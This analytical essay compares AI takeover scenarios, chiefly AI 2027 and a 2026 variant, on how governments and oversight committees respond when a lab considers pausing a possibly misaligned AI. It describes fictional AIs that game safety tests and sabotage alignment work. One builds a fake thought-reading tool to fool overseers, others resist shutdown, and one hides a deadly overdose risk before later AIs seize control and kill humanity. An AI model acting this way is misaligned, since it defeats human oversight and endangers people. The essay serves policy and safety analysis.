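# How AI takeover scenarios depict governments responding to a lab's safety pause

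## The scenarios and the decision they share

An AI takeover scenario is a dated, step-by-step story of how AI systems could gain control that humans cannot take back. Some of these stories end in takeover and some in a narrow escape. Their authors are mostly forecasters and AI safety researchers, who use the stories to argue about what companies and governments will or should do as AI becomes more capable than people. In several of the best-known stories, an AI company finds signs that its best system is working against it, and somebody has to decide whether to stop using the system. The stories differ widely in what governments do at that point and in why the author has them do it.

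Telling this as a story is useful mainly because it forces writers to be specific. Instead of saying "the government would step in", they have to describe a particular body meeting in a particular month, with some facts in front of it and others missing. A reader who disagrees can then point to the step where the story goes wrong. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* because very few people had tried to describe a plausible path through the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. They started from the present day and worked out what would happen next, one period at a time, until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and began again, many times. In the web edition, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, they also credit about 25 tabletop exercises (role-playing games in which people act as governments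 and companies in an unfolding crisis) and feedback from over 100 people. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), US Vice President JD Vance was among the scenario's readers.

The British government also writes scenarios, but uses them to test policy. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures that civil servants can test policies against. In one of them, Take-Off, misaligned systems pose severe risks while racing takes priority over safety. The office assigns no probabilities to the five futures. It also leaves out any intervention by the UK government so that departments can try their own policies in each one, which means the scenarios don't show how the government would respond to a dangerous AI.

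### Four scenarios and three kinds of claim

Four scenarios show governments close enough to the decision to compare.

Kokotajlo and colleagues published AI 2027 on 3 April 2025 with the stated goal of "predictive accuracy". In the scenario, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds an AI researcher named Agent-4 while racing a Chinese company, DeepCent.

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a later variant that explores how the story changes if two American competitors are only a month behind OpenBrain and Agent-4 fights its own shutdown.

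*Anthropic's Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History* (Ruby, 2026) is a mock news report in which the real company Anthropic stops training new models. It was posted to the forum LessWrong on 1 April and labelled as fiction. Ruby wrote it to answer the claim that a lab would be foolish to pause alone because worse actors would move ahead.

The last scenario, Plan A, came out in July 2026. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* post announcing it describes a world where American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and calls this "a recommendation, not a prediction".

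How much weight a government's action deserves depends on the scenario it appears in. AI 2027 is a forecast, so it is wrong wherever Washington would behave differently, but only one of its two endings is the team's best guess. The AI Futures Project explains that the team first wrote the ending in which the race continues, because that seemed most plausible, and then worked out what would most likely leave humans in control, starting from the same point. Officials choose caution in the slowdown ending because a hopeful outcome required it. The team prefers slowing down to racing, but does not endorse many of the choices in either ending.

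The variant has a similar limitation. Besides the two main changes, the AI Futures Project lists some smaller assumptions, including that the US government reacts somewhat more competently than in the original. The president's firmness in this story is therefore partly assumed, so citing it as evidence that presidents would act firmly would be circular.

Plan A stipulates what the American government does but argues for what China does. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027 and contributed some writing to Plan A, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America is wise "by narrative fiat", while its rivals have to behave believably. Critics can therefore attack China's agreement to a deal as unrealistic, but America's offer of one is closer to a premise, although the AI Futures Project does think the plan is plausible enough to aim for. One reader replied to the announcement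 that the plan seems to assume political leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's whole picture of a race with China by 2028, and that it should say so. This would be a serious objection to a forecast, but it is a weaker one to a recommendation, since, as Kokotajlo told Axios, it is good to recommend the right thing even to an audience that will probably not listen.

The Anthropic story is a thought experiment about how the world would react if the company paused. When a commenter objected that Anthropic would never pause in this way, Ruby found the objection compelling but replied that the goal was to explore what would happen if it did. The governments' reactions are therefore the part to judge, and Ruby later conceded that some of them look implausible, especially how fast five countries issue a joint statement and how many helpful things happen at once. Another commenter doubted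 that anyone can judge the reactions separately from the plausibility of the pause, because how the world reacts depends on what evidence the company shows when it stops. That seems right, and it limits how much the story can support.

### Misalignment and the evidence for it

A misaligned AI has goals other than those its developer intended. Developers train a modern AI on examples and rewards, rather than writing its goals in line by line, and hope that it absorbs the rules they have in mind. In the AI Futures Project's story, this goes wrong because the training process can check honesty only in a narrow range of tasks. Everywhere else, an answer that merely looks honest scores just as well. Agent-4 ends up with the goals of succeeding at tasks and pushing AI research forward, and it treats the rest of its instructions as an annoyance. Its predecessor, Agent-3, was misaligned in a milder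 sense because it flattered people and covered up failures but did not plot. Agent-4 is adversarially misaligned, meaning it knows its goals differ from the company's and works against the company to pursue them.

The narrator tells the reader all this, but OpenBrain's staff don't know it. If an AI tells fewer detectable lies as training goes on, it may have become more honest or better at lying. Either change would lower the number of lies detected, so the drop barely helps anyone tell which has happened. Safety tests have the same weakness if the AI can recognise them, and Agent-4 can, because the tests are shorter and simpler than its daily work.

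What the safety team does have is a collection of oddities:

- Adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some alignment tasks. Noise ought to make a system worse, so this looks as if Agent-4 had been spending effort on subtle sabotage.
- Probes, which are tools that read a model's internal activity for signs of particular topics, keep flagging deception and AI takeover, sometimes in work that has nothing to do with either.
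- Experiments on models that researchers made misaligned on purpose show that the company's methods could not reliably detect or remove scheming.

This evidence is inconclusive. Probes give false positives, and the experiments on purpose-built models show that OpenBrain would not know if Agent-4 were scheming, which is alarming, but they do not show that it is. The less worried staff add that Agent-4 could do little harm anyway while Agent-3 monitors it inside secure data centres. Since well before Agent-4, OpenBrain has generally held that the burden of proof lies with the naysayers.

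The other stories leave it unclear how dangerous the AI is. In the AI Futures Project's variant, officials oversee a week of elaborate testing, and human scientists still find the results ambiguous. In Ruby's story, Anthropic says only that its safety techniques are not adequate for models at this level. One commenter complained that powerful people will not do anything unusual until somebody produces a smoking gun. If that is true of governments, it's a problem, because an AI that is good at hiding its aims won't leave that kind of evidence.

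### What a pause costs

In a safety pause, a company stops training its most capable AI, or stops using it internally, because of evidence that it is unsafe. The company's other work can continue. In Ruby's scenario, for example, Anthropic stops training new models but keeps selling its existing products. "Safety pause" is a narrower term than "pacing", which became common in 2026. IFP, a Washington think tank, calls "pacing" vague because it could cover many different policy measures.

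The main drawback of a pause is that rivals can catch up. In the AI Futures Project's story, OpenBrain's nearest competitor, DeepCent, is two months behind when the argument over Agent-4 breaks out. If OpenBrain stopped completely, DeepCent would catch up in two months at OpenBrain's old speed, or later if it moved more slowly. Nobody can say how long it will take to find out what is wrong with Agent-4, so OpenBrain can't know whether the pause would outlast its lead.

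The speed of research raises the stakes of a pause. With Agent-4, OpenBrain makes about as much algorithmic progress in a week as human researchers alone would make in a year, so a four-week halt to research would forgo roughly four years of progress at the human pace. Defence officials in the story already worry that a six-month lead could leave an opponent defenceless against cyberattack.

The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4, bring back Agent-3 and have it design a successor that people can understand and trust, even if that successor is less capable. This is less drastic than halting development. With Agent-3 in June, OpenBrain was making progress at ten times the human pace, the same rate as DeepCent in August. On those numbers, going back to Agent-3 would not by itself put OpenBrain behind. Its lead would shrink to the extent that it put its effort into making AI trustworthy instead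 of more powerful, which is the purpose of the pause.

People at real companies describe the same bind. After more than a thousand AI company employees called for tools to slow development in July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that experts think no company can credibly slow down alone, because it would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. By September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) was describing executives and researchers who thought they could not safely slow the race by themselves and wanted governments, rivals or outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone. But in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the OpenAI scientist Alex Zhao warns that fear of falling behind could drive governments, too, to tolerate catastrophic risks.

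### Who decides, and what governments can do

The branch point of a scenario is the decision from which its different endings follow. In the AI Futures Project's AI 2027, that decision is a vote on whether to keep using Agent-4 inside OpenBrain. OpenBrain never pauses on its own. Its safety team asks for a pause, its leadership hesitates, and the decision then goes to a joint Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials.

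Of the four scenarios, only Ruby's shows governments reacting to a pause that a company has already begun. In the others, they react to evidence, to a request, or to the race as a whole. This matters because officials can decline to start a pause by doing nothing, but to end one they must get a company to do something it believes is dangerous.

Governments have roughly six responses open to them, and most appear somewhere in these stories.

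| Response | What officials do | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Staying out, or not knowing | They leave the decision to the company, or never hear of it in time | AI Futures Project: Britain stays in the dark because OpenBrain promised to share models before "deployment" and counts only external release |
| Backing the pause | They support the company with statements, hearings, new laws or checks on its evidence | Ruby: Britain's AI Security Institute offers to verify Anthropic's concerns |
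| Joining the decision | They take seats on a body that decides together with the company | AI Futures Project: the Oversight Committee |
| Ordering a shutdown | They require the company to stop running the system | AI Futures Project: the President's order on Agent-4 |
| Pressing the company to continue | They use persuasion, contracts or legal powers to keep the system in use or get it back | Absent from Ruby's story, the one with a paused company |
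| Negotiating a pause with other states | They seek limits that bind rivals as well | Astral Codex Ten: the joint American and Chinese regime in Plan A |

A government can pursue, or at least prepare for, several of these at once. Two months before the vote in the AI Futures Project's story, the White House has a plan to use the Defense Production Act, the US law that lets the President direct private industry for national defence, to take data centres from trailing companies and give them to OpenBrain. A much smaller group is planning for an AI that goes rogue, and has agreed with the company on an emergency shutdown system for data centres. Diplomats are considering what an AI arms control treaty might look like, but officials would rather widen America's lead than sign one, and China's overtures lead to no agreement.

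## AI 2027: one committee, two votes

By August 2027, when the White House draws up those plans, it has given OpenBrain more or less what the company wants for half a year. It has done so even though about 50 officials have known since at least January the full capabilities of Agent-2, the model OpenBrain was then using to speed up its own research. The AI Futures Project counts 15 of them in the White House, ten each in the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the cybersecurity agency CISA, and five in the US AI Safety Institute. Between February and October the government becomes much more willing to interfere, and its reasons shape the committee that eventually decides about Agent-4.

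### From a briefing to a committee

In February, OpenBrain presents Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the AI Safety Institute, largely to stay on good terms with them. AI 2027 depicts the executive branch as basically the only body that can stop the company, because Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or deferential, and too poorly informed. A friendly White House can also reduce bureaucratic delays, override state laws and perhaps slow down competitors.

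Officials worry mainly about hacking. Agent-2 is a little worse than the best human hackers, but OpenBrain can run thousands of copies at once, and AI climbs from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. One cabinet official suggests nationalising the company, but others think this is premature. A staffer writes the President a memo with options from business as usual to full nationalisation. He defers to advisers from the tech industry, who warn that nationalisation could ruin a valuable company, and only adds some security requirements to OpenBrain's contract with the Defense Department.

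Max Harms, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds AI 2027's President too sane and too predictable. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, which speaks only for its author, Harms claims to have no idea how Donald Trump will handle AI and doubts that it would be his second priority, though it might be the Defense Department's. Harms still finds it plausible that the President would do nothing, especially if other things distract him. The outcome in February would then be the same, but for a different reason. The reason matters in October because better advice might change the mind of a President whose advisers had persuaded him to hold back, but would have less effect on one who wasn't paying attention.

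Shortly after the briefing, China steals a copy of Agent-2. The White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team to protect its secrets, and authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do no serious immediate damage. By May the contract requires a security clearance for anyone working on OpenBrain's models. Some foreigners lose their places, as do some employees who sympathise with AI safety and are feared as potential whistleblowers. A measure against Chinese spies therefore removes some of the people most likely to raise the alarm about a misaligned model. Five months later, that alarm reaches people outside OpenBrain only through a whistleblower.

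In July the trailing American companies realise that they can't compete and push for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but they are too late because OpenBrain has enough support from the President. Their motive is so obvious that an official could dismiss the request without considering its merits. A better reason for caution emerges the same month, when OpenBrain is about to release Agent-3-mini, a cheaper version of its best model. An outside evaluator finds that, after extra training on public data about biological weapons, the model gives amateurs alarmingly good instructions for designing one. The government believes that terrorists who got hold of the model itself would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation. No official in the story objects when OpenBrain releases it anyway, running on the company's own servers, where it is very hard to misuse.

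In August the President, who is used to people flattering him and then betraying him, wonders whether the AIs could be doing the same. OpenBrain assures him that its systems are fully obedient, and the White House returns to the race with China. It tightens chip export controls and wiretaps OpenBrain's employees. Besides the plan to take over rivals' data centres, it asks the Pentagon to plan physical attacks on Chinese ones.

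Planning for a rogue AI is less thorough. The intelligence agencies worry mainly that such an AI would escape and ally with a foreign adversary, and nobody is sure how to prevent that. The emergency shutdown system is meant for data centres where "anything suspicious" turns up, but nobody uses it in September when Agent-4 shows several suspicious signs.

The government changes its behaviour only after somebody leaks the safety team's memo about Agent-4 to the New York Times in October. Congress issues subpoenas, and India, Israel, Russia and China join European leaders at summits demanding a pause. The White House was already getting nervous because AI kept improving faster than it expected. According to the AI Futures Project, the White House now fears that the AI is misaligned, that a private company is becoming too powerful, and that people will lose their jobs. It considers replacing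 OpenBrain's CEO with somebody it trusts, but backs off after intense protests from employees. Instead it expands the company's existing contract to create the Oversight Committee, and tells the public that OpenBrain used to be out of control but now has the oversight it needed.

Only one of those fears is about Agent-4's goals. Putting officials on the committee does much to address the worry that the company is too powerful, but it doesn't show whether the model is safe.

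Harms thinks both an oversight committee and a half-nationalisation by contract are plausible, and agrees that employees' loyalty to their companies would hinder anything stronger. But in Harms's MIRI essay, the government takes control for a different reason. The White House starts coercing several labs into working together because of reports that China has taken the lead. Officials who took control for that reason would presumably be even harder to talk into a pause.

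### The arguments on each side

The concerned researchers want OpenBrain to stop using Agent-4, even internally. They tell the committee that research is going too fast, with several years' worth of progress every few weeks, that Agent-4 may be misaligned, and that the whole project has come to depend on it. Agent-4 runs much of OpenBrain's daily business and also its cybersecurity, so the company's security depends on a model that may be misaligned. The researchers conclude that there is a serious chance of AI takeover if OpenBrain keeps trusting Agent-4, a conclusion that doesn't require proof that it is scheming.

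Less worried researchers and executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. They argue that a slowdown would end America's lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with physical strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. Both options seem extreme and unlikely to them.

The two sides could agree on every fact about Agent-4 and still disagree about what to do. Suppose a committee member thinks an AI takeover would be ten times as bad as losing the lead to China. Suppose also that stopping would certainly lose the lead, and that continuing would lead to a takeover if Agent-4 is scheming and do no harm if it isn't. Stopping is then the better choice if the chance of scheming is above one in ten. The people who want to continue say that the evidence is inconclusive, but they never argue that the chance is below one in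 ten. The evidence could be inconclusive even if the chance were one in three.

Supporters of racing could make a better argument. If DeepCent's AI is also misaligned, stopping Agent-4 may only change which AI takes over, and in the slowdown ending DeepCent does come to suspect its own model. But this argument supports a treaty at least as well as it supports racing.

Officials on the committee could help bring about a treaty. A treaty looks unlikely in October partly because American diplomats did not pursue China's overtures in August. The White House has also prepared a plan to protect the lead by giving OpenBrain its rivals' computing power, but no one in the debate mentions it. In the slowdown ending, this is how OpenBrain recovers.

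The CEO, who is only pretending to be neutral, proposes a compromise: Agent-4 will get additional safety training and more sophisticated monitoring, and OpenBrain will continue at almost full speed. The plan is politically appealing because it lets a nervous committee member vote for safety without giving anything up, but it is technically weak. More training could make Agent-4 honest or just better at looking honest, and the company already can't tell the two apart. Monitoring also takes a lot of computing power. The AI Futures Project estimates that if OpenBrain devoted 1% of its computing power to a monitor that needed a tenth as much to run as Agent-4, it could check about a tenth of Agent-4's processing.

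### Two people apart

In the race ending, where AI kills almost everyone, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 inside OpenBrain. In the slowdown ending, where humans keep control, it votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. Assuming nobody abstains, the committee has ten members, and two of them vote differently in the two endings. The AI Futures Project doesn't identify those two or say whether they are executives or officials.

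The story has no rule for breaking a tie. Because Agent-4 is already running, a 5–5 vote would presumably leave it running, so the members who want to slow down need both converts.

The slowdown ending attributes the different vote to immense public pressure and the members' own fears of misalignment. But both endings start from the same leak, memo and briefing, so the pressure and the grounds for fear are also present in the race ending. The ten members weigh them differently. That's a fair way to write a decision that could go either way, but it means readers can't learn from the story what would tip a real committee. The 6–4 split is the margin in each ending, not a forecast that caution has a 40% chance, and the team hasn't assigned odds to the endings.

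### After a vote to continue

OpenBrain announces new safety measures, but they are quick fixes. It changes the document that sets out how the model should behave and retrains the model a little. The warning signs go away. Agent-4 is more careful from then on and designs a successor, Agent-5, whose purpose is to make the world safe for Agent-4.

Agent-5 then sets out to win the committee's trust. It understands office politics better than any group of people, and it has a good idea of what evidence would make the members call a halt and what would make them trust it more. It makes sure they see only the second kind. It builds a fake tool for reading a model's thoughts, which gives accurate results in every test case and then falsely reports that Agent-5's thoughts are benign. The AI Futures Project considers the committee fairly easy to persuade, because it decided months ago that things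 were probably fine, nothing bad has happened since, and China is still close behind. In November OpenBrain gives Agent-5 more autonomy, and the committee is jubilant.

That same month China, where DeepCent is now three months behind, asks for a pause. China's General Secretary understands that the United States could soon use AI to bring down his government, and his own safety researchers have frightened him with their arguments about misalignment. He offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty, and most of the American public wants to negotiate. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why he would stop when he is winning, and he agrees to continue the race.

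No committee vote on this appears in the story. The decision is also hard to reconcile with the October case for continuing, which was partly that a treaty was too unlikely to count on and DeepCent was too close. A month later, a treaty is on offer and DeepCent has fallen further behind, but the answer is the same. The size of the lead doesn't seem to decide the matter, at least for this President.

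The AI Futures Project says December 2027, two months after the vote, is probably the last month in which humans have any plausible chance of controlling their future. Cabinet officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress talk to Agent-5 for hours a day, and its advice is excellent. The government stays in place, but by mid-2028 it almost always accepts Agent-5's recommendations. Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while DeepCent's AI does the same in Beijing. In 2029 the two governments sign a peace deal and hand over to a jointly designed AI that is supposed to serve both countries but serves the two AIs that built it. In 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

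### After a vote to slow down

When the committee votes the other way, OpenBrain at first keeps Agent-4 running but locks the memory bank its copies share, so they have to write to each other in English, which weaker models can read. It also brings in several dozen outside researchers, which quintuples its expertise in alignment. They isolate copies of Agent-4 from different weeks and question each one about its earlier research. The copies contradict each other, and the team works out that Agent-4 has been hiding a much better understanding of how AI systems work inside, which it meant to use to make the next model loyal to itself. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down.

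The decisive evidence comes after the vote. In October, the members who voted to slow down had no better evidence than those who voted to continue, but their vote allowed time for the investigation that settled the question. This is probably the scenario's best argument for a pause, since the committee would never have gotten proof if it had demanded it before slowing down. The AI Futures Project notes that the investigators' findings are enough for OpenBrain's leadership but would have been far more than enough for most people.

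The replacement, Safer-1, reasons in plain English that humans can read. It is still misaligned, but it can't plot much without somebody noticing. It is also weaker. Agent-4 could speed up AI research by a factor of 70, while Safer-1 speeds it up by a factor of 20, which still means 20 months' worth of algorithmic progress at the human pace every month. OpenBrain uses Agent-4 to help train Safer-1 because unassisted humans can no longer keep up with research at this speed.

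The government spends the next few months making sure that America can be cautious without losing the race. In November the President uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects (efforts to build AI as capable as people) of the five companies trailing OpenBrain and sell OpenBrain most of their computing power. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%, compared with about 10% for DeepCent. The companies' leaders agree in return for a place in the merged project. They accept token payments and don't sue, so the government avoids a legal fight over its powers.

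By December OpenBrain has lost its lead in capability. China fears that America, with five times as much computing power, will soon be out of reach. It wants both countries to slow down, and is considering war if that doesn't happen. Diplomats discuss a full pause, a merged international project and an inspection body like the one for nuclear energy. Engineers on both sides think they could verify an agreement, but neither government quite believes them and neither wants to be seen giving in. The governments reach no agreement, and the United States tightens its export controls again.

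In February 2028 the President asks Safer-3, which is by now better than top human experts at nearly everything, what to do next. It offers three options, which are to hold back and let China overtake, to race hard, or to make a deal. It doesn't openly favour any of them, but AI 2027 adds in a note that Safer-3 is itself unsure whether humans might lose control of its successors, and thinks that more room to proceed cautiously would reduce the risk. The President consults his advisers and the committee and chooses to race, under the slogan "We win, they lose".

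In April, when OpenBrain has a superintelligence called Safer-4, some of the safety researchers beg for more time. They have a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe, and it seems to check out, but AIs wrote most of it and most of the tests it relies on. If the researchers made a mistake earlier, they will have no way of knowing until it is too late. The situation resembles October 2027, except that the safety results look better and more is at stake. OpenBrain goes ahead because DeepCent is close behind.

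Safer-2, which arrives in January 2028, roughly matches what Agent-4 could do in October 2027, so returning to a safer design sets the lab back about three months. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, compared with December 2027 in the race ending. A treaty with China follows in July, but two superintelligences negotiate it, and the Chinese one secretly betrays its country in the process. Around 2030, a coup that the AIs planned together brings down the Chinese government. The committee's vote changes which AI wins the race for America. The American government never supports a halt, and it rejects or fails to pursue every chance of one with China until the race is effectively over.

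### Luck in the two endings

The AI Futures Project wrote the slowdown ending second, to give the story a more hopeful outcome. In the MIRI essay, Harms calls the race ending "the only realistic path presented", and says the slowdown contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles" and is best read as an exercise in hope. Harms grants that the slowdown was never meant to be realistic, but suspects it is even less realistic than the team believes.

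The AI Futures Project had conceded much of this in advance. It describes the slowdown as its best guess at how people could muddle through with luck, rude awakenings, intense technical work and virtuous people winning power struggles, and says it makes optimistic assumptions about alignment. The team published it partly because it thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are aiming for something similar, or for something closer to the race ending but with AIs that turn out not to be misaligned. It would like the companies to write down what success looks like to them, even in ten pages. These caveats answer the charge of presenting a miracle as a forecast, but the slowdown still depends on unlikely events.

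Both endings depend on some luck before the vote, since the team thinks it very plausible that nobody would catch Agent-4 in the first place. Several lucky technical breaks quickly follow. Agent-4 lets OpenBrain lock its memory bank, although it runs the company's cybersecurity and could hardly have missed the preparations. Its isolated copies give inconsistent accounts, humans can understand what it was hiding, and the new training method works. Agent-4's acceptance of the lock is the hardest of these to believe, and the AI Futures Project revisited it in the 2026 variant, in which Agent-4 resists.

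The government also gets lucky. Five rival companies give up their projects without suing. China considers war and decides against it. A group of executives and officials, some of whom fantasise about taking over the world, stays united long enough to keep an election fair. These outcomes don't depend on how AI works, so even a reader who expects alignment to be easy has reason to doubt that all of them would go right within a year.

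In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AI releases quiet-spreading diseases that infect nearly everyone before a chemical spray triggers them. *My response to AI 2027* (2025) finds this hard to believe, because better defences could stop even measles from spreading and real-time sequencing of viruses would detect a quiet pandemic early. A world that has nanobots in sight by 2030 should be capable of both. This is a reasonable point about the technology, but it is less clear who would run the defences, since by that stage in the story the AI has captured governments and the media, and any warning would probably have to pass through systems it controls. The objection is more relevant to the committee's vote in October. If societies are harder to kill than the scenario assumes, an AI might have to wait longer before acting, and a government that voted the wrong way might have more than two months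 to notice.

Harms also objects to the scenario's single front-runner. The MIRI essay predicts that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic will stay close together, with no clear leader even in August 2027. If so, a committee attached to one company could vote to slow down while several other companies kept racing, and the vote would have little effect until the President had dealt with all of them.

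### Who can outvote whom

When the Oversight Committee first meets, it consists of OpenBrain's leadership and "several government employees". The AI Futures Project doesn't give the split. A majority of the ten votes is six, so officials with five seats or fewer can't slow OpenBrain down without persuading at least one executive, and executives with six seats can outvote all the officials. The White House has told the public that it now has the company under control, but officials may not have enough votes to control it.

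The concerned researchers brief the committee but don't appear to have votes. No member appears to have been chosen for their ability to judge whether an AI is deceiving its makers. OpenBrain has only about ten alignment researchers with access to the secret project at this point, so there were few candidates.

The committee's legal basis is slight. The White House set it up by amending a 2026 contract with OpenBrain. That contract was made under "other transaction authority", which lets the Defense Department sign agreements outside its normal purchasing rules. Congress didn't create the committee and has no seat on it. OpenBrain cooperates in the story, so the scenario doesn't show what would happen if the company refused to accept a vote.

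After the companies merge in November, the slowdown ending gives the committee more formal powers. It now has five to ten executives, some of them from former competitors, and five to ten officials, including the President, so either group could outnumber the other. The full committee must approve changes to the document that governs the AIs' behaviour. Its orders override those of any single leader, and every member can read the logs of everyone else's conversations with the AI.

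These rules are meant to stop any one member from seizing control of the AIs, and they seem to work. In the 2028 election, the committee gives both parties equal access to the AI, partly out of idealism and partly out of fear of whistleblowers. The rules restrain the President much less abroad, since he consults the committee about China but makes the choice himself. The White House set up the committee partly because one company had too much power, but the committee as a whole answers to hardly anyone and could end up with far more. In an appendix, the AI Futures Project writes that the committee must eventually either hand its power back to democratic institutions or use the AIs to subvert them, and considers both plausible.

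*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) assumes that the US government has taken direct control of AGI development, without arguing that it should. It draws on interviews with experts to suggest how such a project could avoid disaster. It proposes a board at the top of the project that can approve or block the training of new models and any expansion of what the AIs may do.

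| | Oversight Committee | Hastings-Woodhouse's board |
|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | A contract with the company | Action by Congress |
| Members | Company leaders and officials | Technical experts who can assess AI risk |
| When a decision comes up | After a leak | At fixed checkpoints and in emergencies |
| Who has to make the case | Those who want to stop | Those who want to continue |
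| What worried staff can do | Brief the committee | Trigger an emergency pause, or use a protected channel for dissent |

The most important difference is probably who bears the burden of proof. At OpenBrain, the people who want to stop bear it, and they have to win over a majority with only circumstantial evidence. At Hastings-Woodhouse's checkpoints, the project would have to show that continuing is safe. The same circumstantial evidence would then count against Agent-4, which would stay switched off if the board did nothing. The proposal also calls for the project to set risk thresholds in advance, which might have given OpenBrain's emergency shutdown system a more definite trigger than "anything suspicious".

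To get news to the government faster, Hastings-Woodhouse also suggests copying CRITIC, a system that American agencies use to send urgent intelligence to the President and other top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. In AI 2027, the government responds to the memo about Agent-4 only after it has appeared in a newspaper.

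Expertise alone probably would not have saved the committee in the race ending. Agent-5's fake thought-reading tool passes every test, and experts are the people most likely to trust a tool that does. A President who wanted to race could also fill a board with experts who sincerely believed that Agent-4 was fine. The AI Futures Project remarks that alignment is such a young field that it has long been easy to find at least one expert willing to call almost any approach safe, especially their own. Requiring a safety case has a similar weakness once AIs are writing it. By April 2028, AIs write the case for Safer-4. It looks sound, but the researchers who have to rely on it are still asking for more time.

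## A president who orders the AI shut down

When AI 2027's Oversight Committee votes on Agent-4, the only replacement anyone proposes is Agent-3, an older and weaker model from the same company. In the AI Futures Project's 2026 variant, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a second American company has a strong AI that looks more trustworthy than OpenBrain's. The President orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down without a committee vote or proof that it is scheming.

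Steven Veld (2026) wrote the variant as a fellow of MATS, a programme that connects new researchers with AI safety mentors. The AI Futures Project published it on 11 January 2026. Two members of the project, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, helped choose the events and broadly agree that they are at least plausible. The team endorsed AI 2027's race ending more strongly, as it thought that ending the most plausible.

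Veld made two main changes to AI 2027. OpenBrain's American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, start 2027 only a month behind it, whereas the AI Futures Project had imagined the other companies three to nine months behind. Agent-4 also resists when humans try to stop it. The smaller changes are that alignment is slightly easier, AIs rely more on persuasion and manipulation, and the US government reacts "somewhat more competently". Veld kept the original dates because changing too many things at once would muddy the analysis. Five changes are still a lot for one comparison, and the smaller ones matter for the President's decision.

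### Four deaths and a new law

Because the three companies are so closely matched, they race to sell their models as well as to improve them. Some executives would rather keep their best AI for research, but others argue that they need the revenue and investment to keep building data centres. In May and June 2027 the companies release agents that can do much of the world's software engineering and other remote work, and unemployment jumps.

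A hospital network then has NeuroMorph's model, Neuro-2, update the software that dispenses its drugs. To make the software faster, Neuro-2 removes a safety check that rarely triggers. Weeks later, under heavy load, the system lets extra doses through and four intensive care patients die. NeuroMorph's researchers find from its logs that Neuro-2 had identified the risk of an overdose and didn't tell the engineers. In a note to the AI Futures Project's story, Veld explains that training had rewarded speed and never exposed the model to the conditions that caused the overdoses.

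The White House has already put military and intelligence staff on all three companies' security teams, after China stole a copy of Agent-2. After the deaths, it assigns more federal staff, this time to oversee the companies. Congress passes a long-debated bill that requires the companies to give the Department of Energy the weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) of their best models for national security testing. The bill also authorises $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI.

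This law resembles a real bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Senate that September. According to the bill tracker PolicySoup, it would set up a testing programme at the Department of Energy and require developers to supply materials on request, potentially including model weights. PolicySoup lists it as still in committee. A later bill, which would make frontier developers hire licensed outside auditors, may not pass either, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Veld's Congress, by contrast, passes its law within weeks of four deaths.

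The new powers don't help the government notice the problem with Agent-4. OpenBrain's own researchers collect the evidence in September, and a whistleblower gives their memo to the New York Times on 10 October, much as in AI 2027. Nothing in the story suggests that the federal overseers or the department's testers caught it first. If this government is more competent, the difference is in how officials respond to the news report.

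### Two AIs test each other

Some people dismiss the memo as science fiction, but the executive branch wants more evidence. By now NeuroMorph has merged into Elaris, whose best model is Elara-3. The President issues an executive order requiring Elara-3 and Agent-4 to test each other's alignment.

In the AI Futures Project's account, the Department of Energy runs the exercise, and both companies must hand over their model's complete memory and output logs. The department starts several new copies of each AI, isolated from the copies working inside the companies so that they can't collude. Over a week, the two AIs design and run hundreds of tests that would have taken human researchers months to devise. They decode each other's memories and search each other's networks for signs of deception. They also set each other real tasks and watch for sabotage.

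Officials have reason to let Agent-4 examine Elara-3, even though Elara-3 is examining Agent-4. Elara-3 has shown nothing as worrying as Agent-4 has, but it could still be misaligned, and officials would be foolish to rely on it without checking. However, this also lets Agent-4 try to discredit its accuser, which it does by drawing attention to the most suspicious things Elara-3 has done.

This test would have been hard to run in the AI Futures Project's AI 2027, where Agent-3 monitors Agent-4. As Agent-4 improves, Agent-3 comes to understand its internal language no better than humans understand Agent-3's. A close competitor gives the government an examiner that OpenBrain didn't build and that can follow more of what Agent-4 is doing. The examiner also has an obvious conflict of interest, since Elaris would gain from a finding against OpenBrain's AI, but no one in the story objects. Elara-3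 is honest, though officials can't know that when they order the test.

Elara-3 correctly grows more confident that Agent-4 is adversarially misaligned. But Agent-4 has removed the most damning evidence in advance, and the results look ambiguous to human scientists. The department combines its assessment with those of outside experts and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body.

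Their report also concludes that if either model is adversarially misaligned, it could probably protect its goals against further alignment training. The developer would then have to shut the model down and train a new one by different methods to have any hope of an aligned AI. This finding may matter as much as the verdict on Agent-4, because it rules out the extra safety training that OpenBrain's CEO offers as a compromise in AI 2027.

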